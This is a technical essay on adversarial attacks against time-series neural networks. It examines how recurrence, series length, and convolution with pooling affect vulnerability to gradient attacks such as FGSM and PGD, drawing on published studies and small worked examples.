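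The clearest exception is networks that model chaotic systems. In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved that the product of state Jacobians vanishes when a recurrent network settles into a stable point or cycle, and explodes on almost every run when its dynamics are chaotic. The proof covers LSTMs and GRUs as well as simple networks. In experiments, the product decayed in a network trained on a simple cycle and grew rapidly in one trained on the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. A network cannot reproduce a chaotic system without amplifying small differences, and Mikhaeil and colleagues argued that chaotic series are common in climate science, physiology and economics.

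If two nearly identical histories lead to very different futures, any accurate forecaster has to respond strongly to the small difference between them, whether or not it is recurrent. The amplification then comes from the task. Attacks still do damage, because altering the recorded history changes the forecast but not the actual future.

Perturbations can also grow from layer to layer in networks without recurrence. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial perturbations grew about 747-fold between the input and output of ResNet18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers and no loop. If the growth is spread evenly, that is about 44% per layer, compared with 10% per step for the unit with $w = 1.1$, which takes 50 steps to multiply a difference by 117. An unrolled recurrent network differs in that it takes in new perturbations at every layer and applies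 the same weights each time, so an argument that recurrence creates its own weakness has to rest on those two features.

Very strong growth would also hinder the attacker, because the first-order sum holds only while differences stay small, and a fast-growing disturbance soon leaves that range. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed in physical simulations and other repeated computations that chaotic dynamics make a smooth loss highly jagged as the number of steps increases. The gradient is still correct at each point, but it is a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away.

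## The case that recurrence weakens gradient attacks

If most trained recurrent networks shrink disturbances a little at every step, they also shrink the input gradient during backpropagation. If the gradient shrinks by 10% per step, the gradient for a value 100 steps before the end is about 38,000 times smaller than the gradient for the last value. An attacker who relies on the gradient then seems to have no usable signal over most of the series. On this view, recurrence hinders gradient attacks, and something else must explain why they succeed against recurrent models.

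### Near-zero gradients in a speech model

In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2018) reported this problem in models that judge how a person speaks. The models had to tell male from female voices, sad from angry ones, and four speakers from one another. Gong and Poellabauer cut or padded every recording to six seconds, which is 96,000 values at 16,000 values a second.

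Their target, WaveRNN, divides the recording into frames of 40 milliseconds, passes each frame through convolutional layers and feeds the results in sequence to an LSTM with 64 units. In a trained WaveRNN, the input gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 values. They concluded that a gradient attack would meaningfully perturb only the end of the recording. So they built a substitute, WaveCNN, which keeps the design of the early layers but replaces the LSTM with more convolutions. Its gradient covered the whole recording, and it was about as accurate as WaveRNN.

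However, the LSTM takes only 150 steps, not 96,000, because each frame holds 640 values. The gradient is small for roughly the first 94 steps. This much fading is not unusual. With forget gates at 0.9, the direct path through the cell keeps only 0.3% of a gradient after 56 steps.

### A perturbation borrowed from a convolutional model

Gong and Poellabauer applied FGSM twice to each recording, using WaveCNN's gradients, and tested the result on both WaveCNN and WaveRNN. WaveRNN's performance dropped more, even though the attack had not used its gradients.

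| Task | Budget | WaveRNN error, before and after | WaveCNN error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 | 12% → 31% | 12% → 25% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 16% → 48% | 15% → 42.5% |
| Speaker | 0.032 | 31% → 62% | 29% → 44% |

WaveCNN's error rose steadily with the budget. WaveRNN's error hardly changed at small budgets and then rose abruptly beyond a certain size, so which model looks more robust depends on the budget.

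A simple alternative explanation for the transfer is that the two models have the same design for their first 16 layers. Gong and Poellabauer suggested that these layers had learned similar filters even though the models were trained separately. A perturbation that disrupts these filters would do its damage before the LSTM receives any input, so the result would be weak evidence about the effect of recurrence.

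The experiment also lacks a reported noise control for the models. Gong and Poellabauer played white noise of equivalent strength to human listeners but gave no model error rates for it. They treated 50% as the highest possible error on a two-class task, which is true only of a perturbation that merely destroys information. An attack that steers the output can go well past 50%, as FGSM did when it drove a classifier of threes and sevens to 99% error. Errors that level off near chance could therefore be the effect of noise, and the missing error rates would help to check this.

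The paper also does not report a direct attack on WaveRNN, so it shows that the gradients are small but not that an attack using them fails. A simple test would have been to remove the transferred perturbation from the first 60,000 values and see whether WaveRNN recovers. If it did not, the damage came from the end of the recording, where WaveRNN's own gradient was usable.

### What the derivation leaves out

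Gong and Poellabauer believed that vanishing gradients are "an inherent problem of RNNs" and gave a short proof for the simple recurrent network. Because the slope of the hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1, they bounded the state Jacobian by 1 and concluded that a long product of these Jacobians tends to zero.

Their bound leaves out the recurrent matrix $U$, whose largest singular value must be below 1 for the argument to work. Even without $U$, a bound of exactly 1 would not be enough, because the product of a hundred 1s is still 1.

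In an LSTM, how much the gradient fades as it travels back through time depends heavily on the forget gate. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) derives this result while studying whether input gradients can explain a model's decisions. Its formula somewhat exaggerates the fading because it multiplies in the output gate at every step, whereas a gradient travelling back through the cell meets that gate only once. But the paper's experiments found the same pattern as in the speech model, with sizeable gradients only at the last few time steps.

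*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated some of these experiments with a training procedure designed to make gradients more informative, and the LSTM's bias towards late steps disappeared. Fading therefore varies between trained networks, so an attacker has to measure it in each one.

### Small gradients and larger changes

A small gradient means that a very small change to that input value has little effect, but a larger change could still have a large effect. The synthetic data of Ismail, Gunady and colleagues show this. Each series had 100 steps of noise plus a block of raised or lowered values that identified the class. With the block between steps 30 and 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, yet its largest gradients had almost no overlap with the block, so it must have been using values whose gradients were tiny. The gradients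 looked much the same with the block in the first 30 steps, but accuracy was 53.4%, close to guessing, so in that case the network was ignoring the values with small gradients.

They found something similar with an LSTM that classified brain scans by the task the person was performing. Removing the 10% of features with the largest gradients lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the features identified using a modified LSTM with better-spread gradients lowered it by 6%.

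A recurrent network can hold firm against small perturbations and then give way all at once. Take again the one-unit LSTM with a fixed forget gate of 0.9, which has stable states near 2.27 and −2.27. Start its cell at 2.27 and push it down by a fixed amount at each of 100 steps:

- With a push of 0.05, the cell ends near 1.7, almost exactly where the gradient predicts.
- With a push of 0.1, the gradient predicts about 1.2. The cell instead slides past zero after a little over 60 steps and ends near −3.2.

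The push must exceed about 0.08 to move the cell to the other side, because the cell's own dynamics counteract a smaller one. Early pushes are also essential, even though a push 50 steps before the end has less than 1% of the gradient of the last one. Pushing by 0.1 during only the last 50 steps lowers the cell to about 0.6, which is still on the original side. WaveRNN's abrupt failure looks similar, but the resemblance is only suggestive, since shared early layers could also produce a threshold.

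### Why the sign matters more than the size

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so vanishing gradients weaken it less than Gong and Poellabauer supposed. The perturbation is meaningless at early time steps only if the signs there are wrong or the gradients are exactly zero. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) treats discarding the gradient's size as a drawback, because the perturbation no longer points along the gradient. This doesn't weaken the attack when the perturbation limit applies separately to each time step, because changing early values doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change later ones.

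When a model is confident, the size of its gradient can be a poor guide to how much an attack will raise the loss. For a two-class model with a single score $z$ in favour of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, and its slope at $z = 10$ is about −0.000045. This factor's small size shrinks the gradient at every time step but doesn't change any of its signs. By the first-order rule, an attack that lowers the score from 10 to −2 should raise the loss by about 0.0005, but it actually raises it by 2.1 and flips the prediction.

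Gradients that shrink to exactly zero do limit these attacks, but reaching zero takes many steps. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in its attacks to the limited range of 32-bit arithmetic, whose smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. A gradient that starts at 1 takes about 980 steps to shrink to that size if it loses 10% at each step, and about 149 if it halves. The gradients in WaveRNN's 150-step LSTM probably still had usable signs, unless they shrank very fast.

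*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradient masking by the gradient's direction, so fading alone does not count as masking, because a faint gradient can still point the right way. Repeated computation, however, is a known cause of masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to unusable gradients. Some of these defences repeatedly fed the output of one computation into the next, which makes gradients vanish or explode much as they do in an unrolled recurrent network. Attacks designed to work around the unusable gradients broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

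They also listed warning signs of masking. One is a black-box attack beating a white-box attack, which should not happen because the white-box attacker has the same information and more. Gong and Poellabauer's results cannot be checked for this sign without a white-box attack on WaveRNN, but later experiments on LSTMs can.

### Is unrolling too slow?

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) argued in *TSFool* that the loop in a recurrent network prevents direct differentiation, and that unrolling it is too inefficient for series of realistic length. Their attack largely avoids gradients. It builds a simplified model of the classifier's behaviour and uses it to find misclassified series that lie deep inside their true class. It then moves nearby, correctly classified series towards them.

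The first part of the argument relies on Papernot and colleagues, who raised the loop as a potential obstacle and then removed it by unrolling. The second part is hard to reconcile with *TSFool*'s own measurements. On ten UCR datasets, FGSM took an average of 0.0018 seconds per series against an LSTM on a desktop processor, about a thirteenth of the time *TSFool* took. PGD took 0.13 seconds. The series were short, with at most 150 values, so these measurements do not test the claim about length. But the computation needed for backpropagation through an unrolled network grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and Deka and colleagues noted the same for their step-by-step attack.

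Faster training methods have since weakened the argument further. Hess, Götz and Durstewitz (2026), in *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, build on a method that guesses all the hidden states at once and corrects them together by Newton's method, which lets a graphics processor work on every time step in parallel. Their version trained nonlinear recurrent networks on sequences of nearly 100,000 steps, up to 870 times faster than sequential training. The underlying method is fast when disturbances shrink over time and slow when they grow, so networks with vanishing gradients are among the fastest to differentiate.

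Wang, Du and colleagues report average success rates of 72% for FGSM, 77% for PGD and 88% for *TSFool*. The FGSM and PGD figures probably understate how well those attacks worked. On three two-class datasets, the success rate of Auto-Attack, an ensemble that includes gradient attacks, matches the LSTM's original accuracy to the last digit. This would happen if the attack reversed every prediction, turning the model's earlier mistakes into correct answers, and the success rate counted every series misclassified after the attack.

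The same reading makes the transferred attack look very weak. Its average success rate was 19.5%, using perturbations that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had computed on a ResNet. On the heartbeat dataset ECG200 the rate was 27%, but the LSTM already misclassified 26% of the unperturbed series. These LSTMs shared no early layers with the ResNet, so the contrast with WaveRNN supports the view that shared layers allowed the speech attack to transfer.

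FGSM and PGD used large perturbations, averaging 37% and 23% by *TSFool*'s measure of relative size, against 4.6% for *TSFool* itself. The difference is partly due to running every attack at its default settings. The C&W attack, which also uses gradients but minimises the size of the perturbation, averaged 5.2% with a success rate of 70%.

One comparison does favour the idea that recurrence hinders gradients. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses only the model's predictions, succeeded on 83% of series with perturbations averaging 3.9%. PGD used perturbations almost six times as large and succeeded less often. Athalye and colleagues described this pattern as a warning sign, and it suggests that the gradients of some of these LSTMs were misleading. It is the best evidence for masking in this group of experiments. However, poor default settings could also have produced it, and *TSFool*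 did not run the same attacks on a non-recurrent model, so the experiments do not show that recurrence caused the effect.

### Where an attack has to act

Fading more clearly affects where an attack is placed than whether it succeeds. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) measured how strongly each input affects the final hidden state, using the size of $\partial h_T / \partial x_t$ in networks with 200 units that read 100 steps. In untrained simple recurrent networks, a few recent steps dominated. In networks with an orthogonal recurrent matrix, which preserves the length of every vector, the influence was spread roughly evenly across the steps.

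If a trained model behaves like the first of these, only a few terms in the sum $\sum |g_t|$ are large. A small perturbation then does damage only if it falls within the last few steps, and adding earlier history to the series barely helps the attacker. But Dobson and Ragni also trained a simple network to add two marked numbers from a sequence, and the pattern reversed. The influence was stable over about the last ten steps and rose sharply for earlier ones. That network never learned the task, and they tested no LSTM or GRU, so their results show that late steps can dominate, but not how often they do.

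Their main subject was the number of independent directions in which the inputs can push the final state. They placed the matrices $\partial h_T / \partial x_t$ side by side in one large matrix and computed its stable rank,

$$s = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, largest first. In both the simple and the orthogonal networks the stable rank levelled off far below 200. Dobson and Ragni regard this as a limit on memory, because different inputs become hard to tell apart in the state.

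The same limit helps an attacker, because changes at different time steps push the state in similar directions and can be made to add up. Among perturbations of the same Euclidean size to a series of $N$ values, the most effective one moves the final state $\sqrt{N/s}$ times as far as a typical random one, where $s$ is the stable rank. With 100 values, that is twice as far at a stable rank of 25 and five times as far at a stable rank of 4. The prediction gets worse only if the output depends on the directions in which the state moves.

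Late inputs clearly dominate in trained state space models, which are close relatives of recurrent networks with a state update that is linear in the old state. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that an input's influence within one layer falls exponentially with distance when every entry of the update matrix lies strictly between 0 and 1. They then trained models to classify small photographs, each read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. Random noise on the last 32 pixels cut the accuracy of Mamba, a state space model, from 67.4% to 12.6%, while the same noise on the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. A transformer, which has no recurrent state, lost more accuracy from noise at the start than at the end. Wang, Cai and colleagues called this an adversarial attack, but they used no gradients, and the experiment shows only which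 inputs matter.

An attacker may not need to change the informative part of a series. In one of the brain-scan experiments, a rest period followed each task, and models trained only on the rest period did no better than chance at identifying the task. Yet more than 70% of the LSTM's most sensitive features came from that period.

Late steps lose this special position when a model produces outputs throughout the series. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested agents that control simulated machines and keep a recurrent state as a running estimate of their surroundings. Perturbations in the first half of an episode could corrupt the state before it settled and affect decisions after the attack had stopped. Perturbing every second frame still did substantial damage, so one clean frame between perturbed ones was not enough for the state to recover fully.

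## The case that series length matters more than architecture

An attacker who slightly changes every value in a long series can move a model's output a long way, even if the model has no hidden state in which the perturbations could grow. On this view, reading a series of 1,000 steps is enough to make a model vulnerable, and its architecture matters much less.

The argument goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who showed that changing each input to a linear model by at most $\epsilon$ can shift its output by up to $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of the weights. Doubling the number of inputs therefore doubles the possible shift if the average weight size stays the same.

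Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that standard methods give a neuron smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, so that its output doesn't grow with their number. With $d$ inputs, a typical weight has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. The attacker's effect is then proportional to $d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$, so it doubles only when the number of inputs quadruples.

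### One neuron with 24 or 1,000 inputs

Take a linear neuron that reads all $d$ values of a z-normalised series through weights of $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, with signs chosen at random. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst-case shift in its output is

$$0.1 \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = 0.1\sqrt{d},$$

which is 0.49 for 24 inputs and 3.16 for 1,000. If the perturbation has random signs instead, the typical shift is 0.1 at either length.

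Without the attack, the neuron's output has a typical size of 1 in both cases, so the attack moves it by half that on the short series and three times that on the long one. If the weights had stayed as large as they were with 24 inputs, the shift for 1,000 inputs would have been about 20.

The attack would have the same effect at every length only if the weights shrank as $1/d$, as they do in a plain average. Moving every value by 0.1 moves the average by 0.1, whether the series has 24 values or 1,000.

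### The square-root law in deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs in a wide class of deep networks before training. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Every neuron after the input has a ReLU, which blocks half of the signals independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path from input to output passes through a layer twice.
- Every weight has a mean of zero and a variance of $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of connections into its neuron. He initialisation, a standard way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks, ensures this.
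- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- The paths are symmetric: those starting from any one input value meet the same numbers of incoming connections as those starting from any other.

Under these conditions, the derivative of a class score $z_c$ with respect to a single input value $x_t$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_t}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{d},$$

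so each derivative has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The first-order damage, $\epsilon \sum |g_t|$, then grows as $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The number of layers and their widths drop out.

The proof sums over every path from an input value to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are active, and zero otherwise. Squaring this sum and averaging over the random weights removes the products of different paths, because the weights are uncorrelated with mean zero. At each neuron, multiplying the weight variance of $2/n$ by the one-half chance that the ReLU is active gives $1/n$.

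That is also the probability of choosing a particular connection in a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards. The walk must end at some input value, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. By symmetry, the walk ends at each of the $d$ input values with probability $1/d$.

A corollary extends the result to any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers, including convolutions that skip positions. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at many positions, but each path crosses a layer only once, so no path contains the same weight twice. The symmetry is only approximate near the ends of the input, where fewer filter positions overlap.

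The theorem describes starting weights, and training changes them. Whether the square-root law survives training is therefore an empirical matter.

### Photographs enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the law on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. They enlarged them to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs without adding information. Each of the largest images has 196,608 values, 64 times as many as the original, so under the law the total size of the input gradients should be eight times as large.

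They trained a separate network with eight convolutional layers for each image size. All the networks had the same number of weights, and the filters for larger images read pixels further apart to cover a similar part of the picture.

After training, the sum of the absolute input gradients on test images still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. PGD changed more of the predictions on larger images, although accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on size and, when strong enough, removed it. Accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the dependence disappeared.

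Most of the extra vulnerability appeared on images outside the training set. During training, gradients on the training images shrank until they no longer depended on image size, even without adversarial training, while gradients on test images grew and kept their square-root dependence on image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that networks revert towards the properties of their random starting weights on inputs outside the training data.

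A second experiment shrank detailed photographs that were originally 256 pixels on each side. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as in the first experiment. But this time the extra detail helped adversarial training, which gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the original photographs than on the shrunken ones.

### Data or classifier?

A classifier need not be more vulnerable on the enlarged photographs. It could average each block of copied pixels and classify the resulting small image. A perturbation within the budget on the large image would stay within the same budget after averaging, so the extra pixels would not help the attacker. The added vulnerability must therefore come from ordinary training.

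Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, identified a mechanism that could produce this fault. When all the training data lie in a subspace, they vary in only some of the available directions. Each training update to a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so the weights in the unused directions keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit.

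If $\ell$ of $d$ directions are unused and $k$ of $m$ hidden units are active, the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$ with high probability. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels leaves more than 98% of directions unused, so with half the units active, the bound is about 0.5. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce this gradient, which fits the finding that strong regularisation removed the effect of image size. The proof covers only fully connected two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained.

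A rival explanation is based on high-dimensional geometry. If the data spread out evenly enough over a space with many dimensions, most points lie close to the boundary of any region a classifier might draw. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images. The share of the space that each class occupied shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose, which made the geometric guarantee examined in the paper meaningless for these images.

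They nevertheless found that higher resolution made attacks easier. They trained 192 networks on images from 64 to 400 pixels a side and measured the mean squared change per pixel that PGD needed to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell about 6-fold on food photographs and over 20-fold on the generated images, which the networks classified by the program that made them.

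If the Euclidean length of the gradient does not depend on $d$, neither does the Euclidean size of the perturbation needed. The square-root law therefore implies that the mean squared change should fall in proportion to the number of pixels, which here means 39-fold. For an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image network, it fell about 8-fold on food and about 130-fold on generated images, so the same architecture was far more sensitive to resolution on the second task. The law predicts the direction correctly in trained networks, but the rate depends heavily on the task, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much comes from the data and how much from the network.

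### From large gradients to changed predictions

A large gradient does not guarantee that a small perturbation changes the prediction, because the gradient may change along the perturbation's path. For random networks, other theorems show that a small perturbation is enough. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proved that following the gradient flips the output of most fully connected networks whose layers get steadily narrower, over a distance of about $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the Euclidean length of the input. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that one step is enough in two-layer networks, including very wide ones.

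For a z-normalised series, $\lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{d}$, so the distance is about 1 at any length. Spread evenly, this distance changes each step by about 0.20 in a series of 24 values and 0.03 in a series of 1,000, up to a constant factor.

Proofs for convolutional networks came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that small damaging perturbations exist for them but did not show how to find one. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a smaller perturbation, of order $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, is enough and that a single gradient step finds it with a probability of at least 95%. Their proof requires smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, a fixed number of layers, and widths that do not increase too much from one layer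 to the next. It also requires a final layer with a separate random weight for every position, which excludes global average pooling.

### Average pooling weakens the law

The exclusion matters because the usual convolutional classifiers for time series end in global average pooling. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for networks with average pooling, in which a layer that averages non-overlapping groups of $a$ values divides the input gradient by a further $\sqrt{a}$. This happens because the layer's fixed weights of $1/a$ are smaller than random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{a}$.

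Global average pooling over a series has $a = d$. Each derivative then has a typical size of $1/d$, so their sum no longer grows with length. Ignoring batch normalisation and effects at the ends of the series, the theory predicts that length makes no difference at the start of training for the fully convolutional network of Wang and colleagues.

Training undoes part of this protection. In networks with six convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, replacing skipped positions or max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each group) with average pooling made attacks less effective at almost the same accuracy. But after training, the gradients were about ten times as large as at the start, and the networks were more vulnerable than the theorem implied. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not explain why.

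One possible reason is that averaging also dilutes the useful signal. An informative spike that lasts 10 steps in a series of 1,000 supplies only 1% of the values in the average, so training has to enlarge other weights for the spike to affect the output. Those larger weights also amplify the attacker's changes to the input.

### Recurrent networks fall outside the theorem

An unrolled recurrent network violates several of the theorem's assumptions. A path from an early value uses the same recurrent weights at every step, so the weights along it are not independent. The paths are not symmetric either, since early values pass through more state updates than late ones. LSTMs and GRUs also use squashing functions and gates where the theorem requires ReLUs.

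The one-unit recurrence $h_t = w h_{t-1} + x_t$ shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Dividing the worst-case shift by the typical size of the output gives these ratios:

| Model | 24 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear neuron reading every value | 0.49 | 3.16 |
| Recurrent unit with $w = 1$ | 0.49 | 3.16 |
| Recurrent unit with $w = 0.9$ | 0.40 | 0.44 |

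With perfect memory, the recurrent unit follows the square-root law exactly. With $w = 0.9$, the ratio hardly changes as the series gets longer, because inputs from more than about 40 steps earlier have almost no effect on the unit. When a recurrent network's memory fades, the relevant length is how far back that memory reaches, so whether series length matters depends on the architecture.

### Finer sampling and longer recordings

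A series can have more values because the sensor measured more often or for longer. Ten seconds of movement measured 100 times a second and fifty seconds measured 20 times a second both give 1,000 values, but the two series pose different problems.

Sampling a signal more finely is like enlarging the photographs. Neighbouring values become nearly identical, and the signal uses a smaller share of the available directions. For example, a signal with no frequencies above 50 Hz, sampled 1,000 times a second, uses about a tenth of the directions. An attacker can add rapid alternations that the signal could never contain. A filter that removes high frequencies would stop this attack, much as averaging blocks of pixels would for the photographs.

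A longer recording brings new evidence as well as new places to attack. Suppose that one class follows a known pattern of size $\mu$ at every step, the other class follows its mirror image, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 covers both. The best classifier compares each value with the pattern and averages the results. The evidence averages $\mu$, the attacker can subtract $\epsilon$ from it, and the noise in the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the error rates are:

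| Size of pattern | Steps | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 | 7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.05 | 24 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 6% | 94% |

Even for a linear model, the effect of series length depends on the size of the pattern relative to the attacker's budget. A longer recording protects the classifier if the pattern is larger than the budget. If the pattern is smaller, the added length makes the classifier accurate on ordinary data but almost always wrong under attack.

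The distinction between the number of values in a series and the duration it covers matters even without an attacker. *STELLA* (2026), a system that recognises human activities from motion sensors, tested two ways of lowering the sampling rate, either keeping each window's duration and reducing the number of values or keeping the number of values and extending the duration. On one dataset, halving the rate at a fixed duration lowered accuracy by less than 0.35 percentage points. On another, halving the rate with a fixed number of values doubled the duration and raised accuracy by 3.37 points. Even longer windows did worse because they often contained more than one activity. *STELLA* measured performance only on clean data, but attacking models trained in both ways would separate the effect of the number of values from the effect of duration.

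### Experiments that vary the length of a series

No study since 2025 appears to have varied only the length of a classified series under gradient attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues noticed in 2019 that short series were harder to attack, but they compared datasets that also differed in difficulty, size and number of classes.

In forecasting, a longer window can also restrict the attacker. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) pointed out in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that each recorded value appears in many overlapping windows, and that standard attacks perturb it differently in different windows. An attacker who alters the record itself can choose only one perturbation per value, and with a longer window that perturbation has to work for more forecasts.

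*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) reports PGD attacks on large pretrained forecasters that read 128 values for short-term forecasts and 256 for longer ones. Short-term forecasts were usually more vulnerable. But the input length and the forecast horizon changed together, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

Random noise can't substitute for an attack when comparing series lengths, because the square-root law concerns perturbations whose effects add up, and the effects of random noise mostly cancel. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of BiLSTM Forecasting Models to Sequence Length* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) tested noise but not attacks. It compared windows of 10 and 30 steps in LSTMs that read temperature records in both directions. With noise added, the longer window lowered the error by about 5% to 7% on two large hourly datasets and raised it by 12% on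 a daily dataset with only 1,426 records.

The argument from length also assumes that the attacker can change every value. If the attacker can change only 24 of the 1,000 inputs to the linear neuron, the worst-case shift falls from 3.16 to 0.08, well below the 0.49 for a series with 24 values. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) reports this kind of reversal in classifiers of bank customers' transactions. Longer histories were more robust, and the attacker had to add more false transactions to change the prediction.

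## The case that convolution and pooling create the weakness

A convolutional network slides the same filter along the whole series, so a short pattern that activates the filter at one position activates it everywhere. An attacker can repeat such a pattern from end to end, and global average pooling then combines the responses into one large change. On this account, the architecture makes convolutional classifiers fragile, whatever the length of the series.

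### A sawtooth on a flat series

Take the filter (1, −2, 1), which measures how sharply a series bends at each step:

$$y_t = x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1}.$$

A ReLU and global average pooling turn these values into a single feature:

$$p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0, y_t).$$

On a flat series every $y_t$ is zero, so $p = 0$. If we add a sawtooth that alternates between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, the filter gives $4\epsilon$ at each low point and $-4\epsilon$ at each high point. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and $p$ rises to $2\epsilon$. Apart from small effects at the two ends, $p$ is the same for a series of 24 steps as for one of 1,000.

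Noise with random signs also raises $p$. The three values under the filter have eight possible sign combinations. The filter outputs $4\epsilon$ for one of them, $2\epsilon$ for two, and zero or less for the other five, so the average after the ReLU is $\epsilon$. Noise therefore raises $p$ half as much as the sawtooth does at any length, whereas in a linear model the attack's advantage over noise can grow with the square root of the length. A threshold increases the sawtooth's relative advantage, so if the network subtracts $2\epsilon$ before the ReLU, the sawtooth raises $p$ by $\epsilon$ and noise by only $\epsilon/4$.

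The effect depends on the ReLU, because without it the responses of $4\epsilon$ and $-4\epsilon$ would cancel and $p$ would not change. A sawtooth works best where the series is nearly straight. Along any stretch where the series already bends upwards by more than $4\epsilon$, the ReLU stays on throughout and the responses cancel.

The pattern also has to suit the filter. A square wave that switches between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ every ten steps raises $p$ by only $0.2\epsilon$, and a constant shift leaves $p$ unchanged. A filter that averages three neighbouring values responds more to a constant shift of $\epsilon$, which moves its output by $\epsilon$ at every step, than to the sawtooth, which moves it by $\epsilon/3$ in alternating directions. Since a network can learn both kinds of filter, the most damaging pattern need not be jagged.

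### Pooling limits the effect of length

Each input value reaches three filter outputs, with weights 1, −2 and 1, and each output makes up $1/T$ of the average. The derivative of $p$ with respect to one input value therefore cannot exceed $4/T$ in size, and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_t}\right| \le 4$$

for any $T$. The argument extends to deep networks. If the derivatives of each final feature $S_k(t)$ add up to at most $C$ in absolute value, those of the class score $z_c$ add up to at most $C \sum_k |w_{c,k}|$, which does not contain $T$.

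This is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer series are more vulnerable. The bound holds after training, unlike the pooling result of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, but training can offset its effect by enlarging the weights.

Suppose that one class is flat and the other contains a ten-step burst alternating between +0.5 and −0.5. The burst gives $p = 10/T$, which is 0.42 over 24 steps and 0.01 over 1,000. For the burst to have the same effect on the class score, the final layer needs a weight about 42 times as large on the longer series. Say that the classifier reports a burst when $p$ passes half the burst's value:

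- Over 24 steps, a sawtooth with $\epsilon = 0.1$ lifts a flat series to 0.20, just short of the threshold of 0.21.
- Over 1,000 steps, the threshold is 0.005, and a sawtooth of 0.0025 is enough to reach it.

The same architecture can avoid this outcome. If the network subtracted 1 before the ReLU, it would still detect the burst but would ignore every perturbation of a flat series within a budget of 0.1, since none can push the filter's output above 0.4. Both solutions are equally accurate on unperturbed data, so ordinary training does not favour the robust one.

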